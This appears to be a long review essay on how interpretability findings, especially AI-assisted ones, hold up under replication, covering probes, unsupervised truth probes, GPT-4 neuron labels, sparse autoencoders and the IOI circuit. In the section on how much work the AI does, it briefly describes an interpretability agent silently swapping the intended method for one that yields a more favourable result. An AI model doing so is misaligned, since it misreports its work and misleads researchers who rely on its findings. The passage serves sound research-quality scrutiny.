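# Replication as a Delayed Quality Check on AI-Assisted Interpretability Findings

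## Interpretability findings, AI assistance and replication

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Its findings are specific, testable claims about a model's internals, such as "this attention head copies the name that occurs only once". Researchers now use AI systems to describe components, write experiment code and sometimes run entire studies, which produces findings faster. Establishing whether the findings are true is harder, because there is no known correct answer to check most of them against. Researchers therefore rely heavily on replication, in which someone else independently tests whether a finding holds. Replications arrive months or years after the finding, if at all, so anyone estimating how much AI has sped up the field can count findings now but will not know until later how many hold up.

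### What the findings are about

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers. Between layers, it holds a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it is small enough to analyze in detail, each list has 768 entries. An attention head is a component that moves information from one token's list to another's. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, twelve in each of its twelve layers.

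*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI), a task in which the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that occurs only once, "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible and found a few in late layers that attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to, which they called name mover heads. This is a finding in the sense used here, and they tested it. The three name movers reproduced the name they attended to in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

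Other findings concern the information in a model's activations rather than its components. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", whose activations may carry features such as "animal" and "pet". To test for a particular feature, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. If a probe can tell French text from other text by the activations alone, the activations contain information about whether the text is French, but the probe cannot show whether the model uses that information.

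Single neurons are awkward units for interpretability work because many of them fire on several unrelated things. Researchers try to get around this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to express each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Training penalizes both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many features at once. If this works, French text and Python code get separate features even when the same neuron fires on both.

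A circuit is a subset of a model's components proposed to carry out a particular behaviour. The IOI circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer the name movers away from "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name.

Much of the evidence for circuits comes from activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input and measures the effect on the output. Rai and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Paris after "The capital city of France is" and Rome after the same sentence about Italy. Researchers can repeat the Italy run with one component's activation replaced by its activation from the France run. If the prediction shifts towards Paris, that component is at least partly sufficient to restore that answer. Patching in the other direction, from Italy into France, tests whether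 the model needs the component.

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or explanation reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Wang and colleagues replaced every attention head outside their circuit with its average output and measured the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. The full model's gap was 3.56, and the circuit came within 0.46 of it, reproducing 87% of the full model's gap. A cruder circuit that left out two of the seven classes of heads did about as well, so Wang and colleagues added stricter tests. They reported that their circuit failed the hardest of them.

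### How much of the work the AI does

A finding is AI-assisted if an AI system did a substantial part of the hypothesising, coding, experimenting or explaining, a definition that covers very different arrangements.

The most modest form of AI assistance is labelling. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) showed GPT-4 the text excerpts on which a neuron fired most strongly and asked for a description. A model then predicted, from the description alone, how strongly the neuron would fire on each token of other text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual firing. They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family as GPT-2 small. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or better, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), and OpenAI, where the work took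 place, acknowledged that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of humans. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a variant that labels a neuron by its effect on the output. In the prompt's first worked example, a neuron that makes "4", "10" and "one" more likely gets the label "numbers".

At the next level of assistance, the AI system writes the experiment code while a person still chooses the question and designs the experiment. This is probably the most common form of assistance now, though hard figures for interpretability are lacking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, its model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's merged code. That figure is self-reported and covers all of the company's code, not just interpretability code.

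With still more AI involvement, an agent designs and runs the study. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 the list of heads in a known circuit and asked it to work out what each one does. In every round, the agent read the last results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component. A person still picked the task and the circuit. *The Story is Not the Science*, by Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), included agents with only a broad goal, such as finding the circuit for sarcasm.

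What a checker has to examine depends on how much the AI assisted. If it wrote a label, the checker tests the label's predictions on new text. If it wrote code, the checker looks for bugs, which can produce a plausible number. If it worked as an agent, the checker also has to consider the hypotheses and methods it discarded, which a finished report can easily leave out. Bai and colleagues therefore ask for the agent's plan and prompts along with its report, so that a reader can notice when the agent replaced the intended method with one that gave a more favourable result without disclosing the change.

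### Kinds of re-examination

Re-examination means any later independent test of a published finding. People use the word "replicated" for several kinds of re-examination, which support quite different conclusions.

The easiest kind of replication is a re-run, which repeats the original analysis with the original code and data. If the numbers match, the code produces the reported results. A re-run cannot show that the code does what the paper describes, because any bug in the code would affect both runs.

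Replication, in the strict sense, requires changing something about the original experiment. A replicator of the name mover finding might write the patching code from scratch, generate fresh IOI sentences with new random seeds and see whether the same heads turn up. This catches bugs and undocumented choices in the original work, but it also produces discrepancies that need careful interpretation. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of IOI prompts right, far below the earlier figure of 99.3%. The model is the same, and the gap most likely arises because the older figure counts how often "Mary" outscores "John", while the newer one counts how often the model's answer is "Mary". The choice of metric can also affect findings about mechanisms. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that measuring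 a patching effect in probabilities instead of raw scores can change which components look important. New code cannot reveal a flaw in the method itself, since both teams use the same method.

Replicating a finding on new data or a new model tests how widely it holds. Haklay and colleagues took a head in another small model, Pythia-160M, that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", and ran it on 150 passages of ordinary text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A failure on new data usually leaves open whether the label is wrong or just narrower than it sounds, and a failure on a new model leaves this even more open. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the answer, but not all of them attended to the two names. This limits the name mover explanation to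 the original model without refuting it there. A success on new data or a new model is stronger evidence than a success on the original data, because the finding had more chances to fail.

The remaining option is to test a rival explanation of the same evidence. The simplest rival is a null model, a comparison system known to lack the claimed mechanism, such as the same network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. In the paper's demonstration, a probe on a language model with random weights still predicted the sentiment of film reviews with non-trivial accuracy. Someone replicating such a probe on a trained model, with new code and new seeds, could get the same good accuracy every time without discovering that a probe on random weights also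 predicts sentiment. These tests can rule out only the rival explanations that someone has thought of.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also distinguishes several ways a finding can be wrong, which correspond fairly well to these tests. Repeating the experiment with fresh seeds and data exposes results that arose by chance. Comparing the results with null models exposes many cases where a study measured something other than what its claim is about. Neither test helps much when several incompatible explanations fit the model equally well. In that case, even a flawless replication may only reproduce the same arbitrary choice among them.

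All of this assumes that the replicator is independent, which a different name on the paper does not guarantee. A replicator is independent if its mistakes would be unrelated to the original team's. Shared code weakens independence, and so does knowing which answer to expect, so Bai and colleagues kept the original report away from their replicating agent. With AI systems, the expected answer may already be in the training data. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number along with their roles. Such a model is not an independent replicator of the IOI circuit. The same worry applies, to an unknown degree, when a copy of the AI model that produced a finding checks it.

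### Why the verdict matters and why it is late

The correct next word in the IOI task is known to be "Mary", but there is no answer key for the mechanism, because training set the model's weights and nobody wrote down the algorithm they implement. Researchers can test their methods on small networks built with a known mechanism, but those tests don't show what GPT-2 small is doing. Rai and colleagues note that, without ground truth for features, researchers turn to proxies such as a probe's accuracy on held-out data. There may not even be a single right answer to find. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the gap between the two names shrank by only 5%, because other heads compensated.

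Without an answer key, the best available evidence for a finding is that it has survived tests it could have failed. Peer review seldom provides such tests because reviewers rarely have time to run the code. Replication does, but any single result is uncertain, since two teams can make the same mistake and a replicator can make errors when repeating a sound experiment. These errors matter less over many findings, so the holding rate, the share of findings that would hold up under adequate independent replication, is a reasonable measure of how good a way of working is.

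The problem is the replication lag, the time from a finding's first publication to the first result of an independent re-examination. Most of the lag is probably spent waiting for somebody to care about the finding, find the time and publish a result that earns little credit. Human evaluators in Bai and colleagues' study needed only 2.2 hours on average to check a piece of research, although they had a checklist and the materials laid out for them, and a full replication takes longer. Lan and colleagues point out that many replications and critiques never become papers and stay in blog posts, chat servers and private correspondence. They also describe two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. It took until 2025 for a third paper to show that each was partly right.

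At any moment, many findings are censored, meaning that their outcome is unknown because too little time has passed or nobody has tested them. The failures on record are only some of those that will eventually come to light. Faster production makes this worse unless checking speeds up too. Ordinary software work shows signs of the same imbalance. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic.

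The raw speedup from AI assistance is the number of findings per unit of researcher time with AI help, divided by the same figure without it. A team that goes from two findings a month to six, with the same people working the same hours, has a raw speedup of three, regardless of the findings' quality. Even this figure is unreliable when it is based on researchers' own impressions. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, cites the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from surveys. The quality-adjusted speedup is the same ratio, counting only findings that hold up. It is lower than the raw speedup if AI-assisted findings fail more often than unaided ones, and equal to it if both fail at the same rate, even a high one. So a high failure rate among AI-assisted findings does not by itself show that a speedup is illusory. That judgement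 also requires the failure rate of unaided findings, and measuring both rates depends on replications that have mostly not happened yet.

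## Claims about probes and features that were re-examined

A finding can fail re-examination because a repeated measurement gives a different result, or because someone shows that the same result would have appeared even if the claim were false. Most of the well-known challenges to probes, neuron explanations and SAEs disputed the conclusions, not the measurements. Nearly all of the challenged findings would have passed a re-run. A holding rate calculated from this record should not count a finding as having held if its numbers are reproducible but its conclusion is unsupported, because other researchers build on the conclusion.

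### Probes and selectivity

In the late 2010s, researchers trained probes on language models' activations to predict grammatical properties of words, got high accuracy and often concluded that the models represent grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that the probe itself might have learned the grammar. If the activations preserve each word's identity, a flexible enough probe can learn that "dog" is usually a noun, even if the model represents nothing about nouns.

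To measure this, they invented control tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. In the matching control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. The model cannot have learned these arbitrary tags, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

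selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang ran both tasks on activations from the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, which the nearly equal scores on the real task don't show.

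The same check called into question a finding about ELMo's layers. Earlier papers had reported that the first layer does better than the second at part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang also found higher accuracy for the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower (26.0 against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe to memorise. The accuracy gap therefore does not show which layer represents grammar better.

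Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the usual precaution against overly flexible probes, but it did not reliably help. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) disputed the view that simple probes are better. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, they argued that researchers measuring how much information the activations contain should use the most accurate probe they can find, since a weaker one only underestimates the amount. That is correct for that question, but most interpretability findings involve the stronger claim that the model has organised the information in a usable form, and selectivity is relevant evidence for that claim. Even a selective probe does not show whether the model uses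 the information. One response to this problem listed in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the information from the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

ELMo is now of historical interest, but the lesson about control tasks also applies to newer models. Selectivity has no agreed threshold, so it is mainly useful for comparing probes or layers.

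### Unsupervised search for a model's knowledge

A probe normally needs labelled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a way to do without them. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no", and records the model's activations for both. A probe *p* then gives each statement a probability of being true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise

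[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

The squared bracket penalises probabilities that do not add up to one, and the other term stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for both statements. The formula does not use the correct answers, but across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the probe beat the models' own answers by 4% on average. Burns and colleagues suggested that such methods might find a model's "latent representation of truth, independent of what a model says".

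EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported that the effectiveness of CCS varied widely between runs, datasets and models, so finding a good probe might take many attempts. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) investigated why CCS did poorly on autoregressive models such as GPT, which produce text one token at a time, and improved its performance on them by replicating an earlier fix. A replicator who ran plain CCS once on a GPT-style model could easily have failed to reproduce the original result without making any mistake.

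*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) made the more damaging criticism, which concerned the inference that a probe satisfying the CCS formula tracks truth. It found that probes of this type failed to generalise in very basic ways, for instance from statements to their negations. It also argued on conceptual grounds that a probe could satisfy the formula by tracking something other than truth, since other properties, such as being believed by most people, also tend to apply to a statement but not to its negation.

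Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that a probe can get the best possible score, zero, without tracking truth. The probe can instead track any yes-or-no property of questions, such as whether the question mentions an animal. It gives the "yes" statement probability 1 and the "no" statement probability 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it does not. Both terms of the formula are then exactly zero.

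The proof shows only that such probes exist. Training a linear probe on real activations might never produce one, so the experiments in the same paper matter more. Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts, such as a random word at the end or the stated opinion of a character called Alice. CCS then often picked up the random word or Alice's opinion instead of the answer to the question. The original accuracy could still be genuine, because in ordinary question-answering datasets the most prominent difference between the two statements may be which one is correct.

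There is decent evidence for the narrower claim that a model's activations can carry the right answer while its output is wrong, at least in models trained to behave this way. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) studied models trained to give wrong answers in certain contexts, and found that probes could still read the correct answer from the activations in those contexts. The best of these probes used labelled examples, however, and there is little evidence that CCS can find the correct answer without them.

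### Explanations of neurons

Researchers have long interpreted neurons by collecting the sentences that activate each one most strongly and looking for a theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) applied this method to BERT, a Google language model from 2018, using several text collections. A neuron often showed a clear theme in one collection and a different, equally clear theme in another. They traced this partly to each collection covering only a small slice of possible English sentences, and partly to the geometry of BERT's activations.

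A re-run would have missed the problem, but testing a second collection of sentences was enough to reveal it, making this one of the easiest checks in the record. The result shows only that a theme in a neuron's top sentences from one source is weak evidence about what else makes it fire, not that the neurons were meaningless.

The earliest AI-assisted case here had the same weakness. When Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, they treated a score of 0.8 or more as a sign that a description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest firing. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied two stricter tests to descriptions in which that scoring method had the most confidence.

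The first test checked whether a neuron fires on the inputs its description names. A neuron described as "years between 2000 and 2003" should fire on those years and not on others. Huang and colleagues wrote text to suit the description, whereas Bills and colleagues had scored descriptions on text sampled from a large collection. The second test checked whether changing the neuron's activation changes what the model does with the concept, as it should if the neuron carries that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons they described showed little or no causal effect on the second.

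The poor causal scores may be due more to the choice of neurons as units of analysis than to GPT-4's descriptions. A model often spreads a concept over many neurons, and other components can compensate for a missing one, as they did for the IOI name movers, so a neuron with an accurate description might have no measurable effect on its own. The errors about inputs are more direct evidence against the descriptions. Neither test shows that GPT-4 did worse than a person would have, because that would require a comparison with human-written descriptions of the same neurons.

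Nobody disputed the correlations behind GPT-4's scores, but they did not show that a high-scoring description is right. Researchers have since largely moved from neurons to SAE features. They still have AI systems write and grade the descriptions, so it remains unclear what the grade means.

### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a small one-layer language model. They reported features for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal language, and human raters found the features much easier to interpret than neurons. Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. When they forced a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to fire very strongly, the model described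 itself as the bridge.

These results suggested that SAEs could list the concepts a model uses. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual evidence for this would look different if the model had learned nothing. They used Pythia, a family of open models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained SAEs on the normal model and on several random versions. In one version, they redrew every weight at random while preserving the mean and variance of each weight matrix. In a second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Another version used Pythia's weights from before training began.

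They also needed a case in which interpretation should fail, so they took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, which left no token with a stable representation.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it. They then gave the same model passages with certain tokens highlighted, and it used only the explanation to classify whether the highlighting matched the feature. The random networks scored much closer to the trained network than to the noise case. Standard measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations showed the same pattern.

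A random network can produce interpretable features because text itself has structure. Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an input *x* is a mixture *Dz* of a few active features *z*, plus some noise. A layer of random weights *W* turns it into *WDz* plus altered noise, which is still a mixture of the same few features. An SAE trained on the random layer can find features such as "fires on this particular token". An AI system will describe these features accurately, but the descriptions reflect the structure of the text and give no information about what the model learned.

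Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguished the trained network from the random ones. They calculated the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is low when a feature fires on one token and high when it fires on many. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained network, as one would expect if later features are more abstract, but stayed low in the random networks. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023 when they trained SAEs on a random-weight version of their small model. Most of the features they could interpret there were single-token ones. Two studies with different models have therefore found this difference between trained and random networks, although entropy is only a rough stand-in for abstraction.

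The paper's conclusion narrowed across revisions. The first version, from January 2025, was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. The latest version states that SAEs may well capture more in trained models than in random ones, but that high average explanation scores cannot establish this. A forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, relays a response from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the results but attributed them partly to the explanation pipeline, which fits the later wording quite well.

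This is probably the most important case in the record for AI-assisted findings. An AI system produced the explanation scores, and they were reproducible, but they were about as high for a network with nothing to explain. More features, or more explanations per hour, would not have fixed that problem.

### Usefulness and stability

Other studies tested whether SAE features are useful for practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared probes that use SAE features with ordinary probes on raw activations across 113 datasets, including under conditions that should favour SAEs, such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAE probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Simple alternatives also achieved results similar to those of SAEs in revealing faulty datasets and misleading correlations.

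Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations and found that ordinary linear probes did better than probes built on SAE features, especially on kinds of request absent from the training data. It announced that it would make SAE research a lower priority. Several members had worked on Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs, so they had little reason to want this result.

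Bricken and colleagues claimed in 2023 that SAE features are more interpretable than neurons. They did not claim that the features make better classifiers than a probe trained for the purpose, so neither study should be recorded as a failed replication. The new results do count against a broader expectation about SAEs. If the dictionary contained a model's real concepts, selecting the right entry should have been a strong way to detect a concept, but it usually was not.

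The most recent change in the record concerns steering, which means changing a model's output through its activations. Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced AxBench, a steering benchmark, and reported that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute this in *Steering LLMs?*, reporting that SAEs can outperform simple baselines. The disagreement is about how well SAEs can do, so neither a poor score for one way of using them nor a single good score settles it. The steering finding is best treated as open until other groups have tested the newer result.

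In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared across seeds. If a researcher reports a particular feature from one SAE, a replicator who trains another in the same way may not find it.

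A feature that appears in one SAE but not in another isn't necessarily false, because several dictionaries can describe the same activations. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful breakdown of the activations, not a complete, universal list of the features a model uses. A claim that "the model has a feature for X" needs evidence from more than one seed, whereas a claim that "this direction affects the output in this way" can be tested directly on the original direction.

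### Frozen baselines

Heap and colleagues randomised the model under study, whereas Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept a trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how strongly each feature fires, and a decoder, which gives each feature its direction. If training finds meaningful features, preventing part of the SAE from learning should sharply lower its scores.

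They built three baselines. The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns. The frozen encoder has random firing patterns, while the decoder and the firing thresholds learn. The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it can turn by at most about 37 degrees.

The main comparison looks bad for SAEs because the baselines scored about as well as a fully trained SAE. They scored 0.87 against the SAE's 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The interpretability score is the accuracy with which GPT-4o mini predicted, from a written description of a feature, whether the feature would fire on a piece of text. Sparse probing measures how well the single best feature detects a concept, such as the sentiment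 of a review. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact and leave others alone, so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

These three scores do not all come from the same baseline. The table shows results for one common SAE design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

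| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder scores well on probing but much worse than a trained SAE on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scores well on editing but worse on probing. Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests over three seeds, two further layers or models and two ways of drawing the random weights. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for sparse probing and in 20 of 30 for causal editing. The abstract's word "match" is too strong for these results. They are still uncomfortable, because a dictionary with random directions can come within a few points of a trained one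 on a test that researchers had used as evidence of meaningful features. With more than 73,000 features to choose from, some will line up with a concept by chance.

It is also unclear how random the soft-frozen decoder is. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any starting direction. However, a direction can turn a long way towards a feature without leaving that range. If the feature is at right angles to the starting direction, the learned direction can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, while unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn quite a lot. A tighter limit of 0.95 reduces the highest possible similarity with such a feature to about 0.31. Under that limit, causal editing fell only to 0.68 and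 sparse probing to 0.64, so the objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

The same paper tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs on these activations. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones.

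The exception was TopK, which allows a fixed number of features to fire on each input. It recovered 43% of the features in that setting. In the easier setting, where all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%, while BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. TopK also recovered features best on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with more realistic correlations between features. But on Gemma's activations, the frozen versions of TopK were again competitive with the trained one, and Korznikov and colleagues suspect that its success depends on the simplified setting. A strict limit on the number of active features suits data with about 20 active features, and nobody knows the corresponding number for a real model.

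Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This is a fair reading because the trained SAEs scored as earlier work suggested they would, and the baselines showed that those scores were weaker evidence than people had assumed.

### A failed replication with connected features

Some researchers go beyond single features and claim to show how features cause one another. Marks and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to find such connections automatically. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David Udell described an attempt to replicate the method in GPT-2 small.

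The method estimates each feature's contribution to the model's prediction by multiplying the feature's activation by the rate at which the loss, a measure of prediction error, changes with that activation. It then estimates how much of one feature's contribution passes through another. These connections, called edges, are supposed to explain why a feature fired. An early feature can affect a late one both directly and through features in between, so Udell's team had to subtract the indirect effects to get the value of each edge.

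In an initial check on the prompt "Copyright (C", the method picked out a feature for words beginning with C that an earlier analysis had also found. The main test was whether, on five prompts, the most important feature just before the output promoted the model's top prediction. It did on two, promoting the closing bracket after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". For "Make America Great", GPT-2 small gave "Again" a probability of 95%, but the top feature promoted capitalised transition words.

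The edges did worse. For both of the successful prompts, the strongest upstream connections came from two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations. The prompts shared at least two of these features, although a closing bracket and the word "question" have little in common. Udell concluded that the method did not explain why the model produced its answers.

The test used only five prompts and a strict standard. After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted various surnames of people called Michael. Udell counted this as a miss, though the feature is relevant to "Jordan". Marks and colleagues had also used different models, so the failure does not show that their results were wrong. Udell attributes it to training SAEs separately on each layer, which he says gives only local approximations that do not combine into a full explanation. He did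 not test this diagnosis, but he points to Anthropic's later work with cross-layer transcoders, which are trained across several layers at once and gave a step-by-step account of how a Claude model adds two-digit numbers.

### The case for sparse autoencoders

Defenders of SAEs point out that Kantamneni and colleagues and the Google DeepMind team looked for concepts they had already chosen and could label, which is the task ordinary probes are designed for. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows in advance what to look for. An SAE may propose a concept that a probe cannot find because nobody has thought to collect examples of it.

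This is a good argument for using SAEs to generate hypotheses, and the negative results do little to weaken it. But using SAEs this way also makes checking harder, because a proposed concept comes without labels, the features differ between seeds, and even features from a random network can get high explanation scores. An AI system can propose thousands of features in the time researchers take to confirm one, because confirmation requires collecting new examples of the concept, seeing whether the feature responds to them, and testing whether changing the feature alters the model's behaviour.

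## Claims about circuits that were re-examined

A claim about a circuit is more ambitious than a claim about a feature. It specifies which components carry out a behaviour and what each one does, and it implies that the rest of the model hardly matters for that behaviour. Researchers have often confirmed the roles of individual components. The evidence that a particular set of components is *the* circuit for a task has held up less well, because it depends heavily on the test method.

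### The IOI circuit

The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small is the most studied case. The claim has three parts: an algorithm (find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other), a role for each of 26 heads, and a faithfulness score of 87%.

The original paper gives good evidence for the algorithm. If GPT-2 small works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the correct name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model scored "John" above "Mary" 23% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

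The paper also contains evidence that the circuit leaves out heads that contribute to the task. A complete circuit should keep behaving like the full model when researchers disable the same heads in both. Disabling random heads, or one class of heads at a time, produced only small discrepancies. But a search for sets of heads that would produce large discrepancies found some for which the gap between the two names' scores differed by up to 3.09 between the circuit and the full model. The full model's normal gap is 3.56.

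Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the faithfulness score. To compute it, researchers ablate, or overwrite, the activations outside a circuit. They can replace them with zeros, an average over similar prompts (mean ablation) or the activations from a different prompt (resampling). They can overwrite a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections, called edges. They can do this at every token or only at the tokens that the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

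One re-examination kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the test. The original test applied mean ablation to whole heads at specified tokens. Ablating edges instead pushed the median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. This is awkward because an edge-level test at specified tokens matches the original hypothesis most closely. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every token. Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave much higher scores than averaging first.

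Scores also varied widely between prompts, which the average did not show. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the full model gave the names nearly equal probabilities on those prompts.

Miller and colleagues tested whether any one way of ablating is simply correct, using tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a network's weights. One program computes the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter x. It uses one edge in its network only for each token's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling preserves this information, so the edge looks unnecessary, but zero ablation destroys it, so the edge looks essential. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer and marked down three automatic search methods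 for missing parts of it, although the methods relied on resampling. All three scored perfectly when judged against the resampling circuit.

A circuit is therefore defined only relative to an ablation method. For IOI, Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include the model's decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if only the choice between names matters. The 87% figure is correct for one narrow question, which should be stated whenever the figure is quoted.

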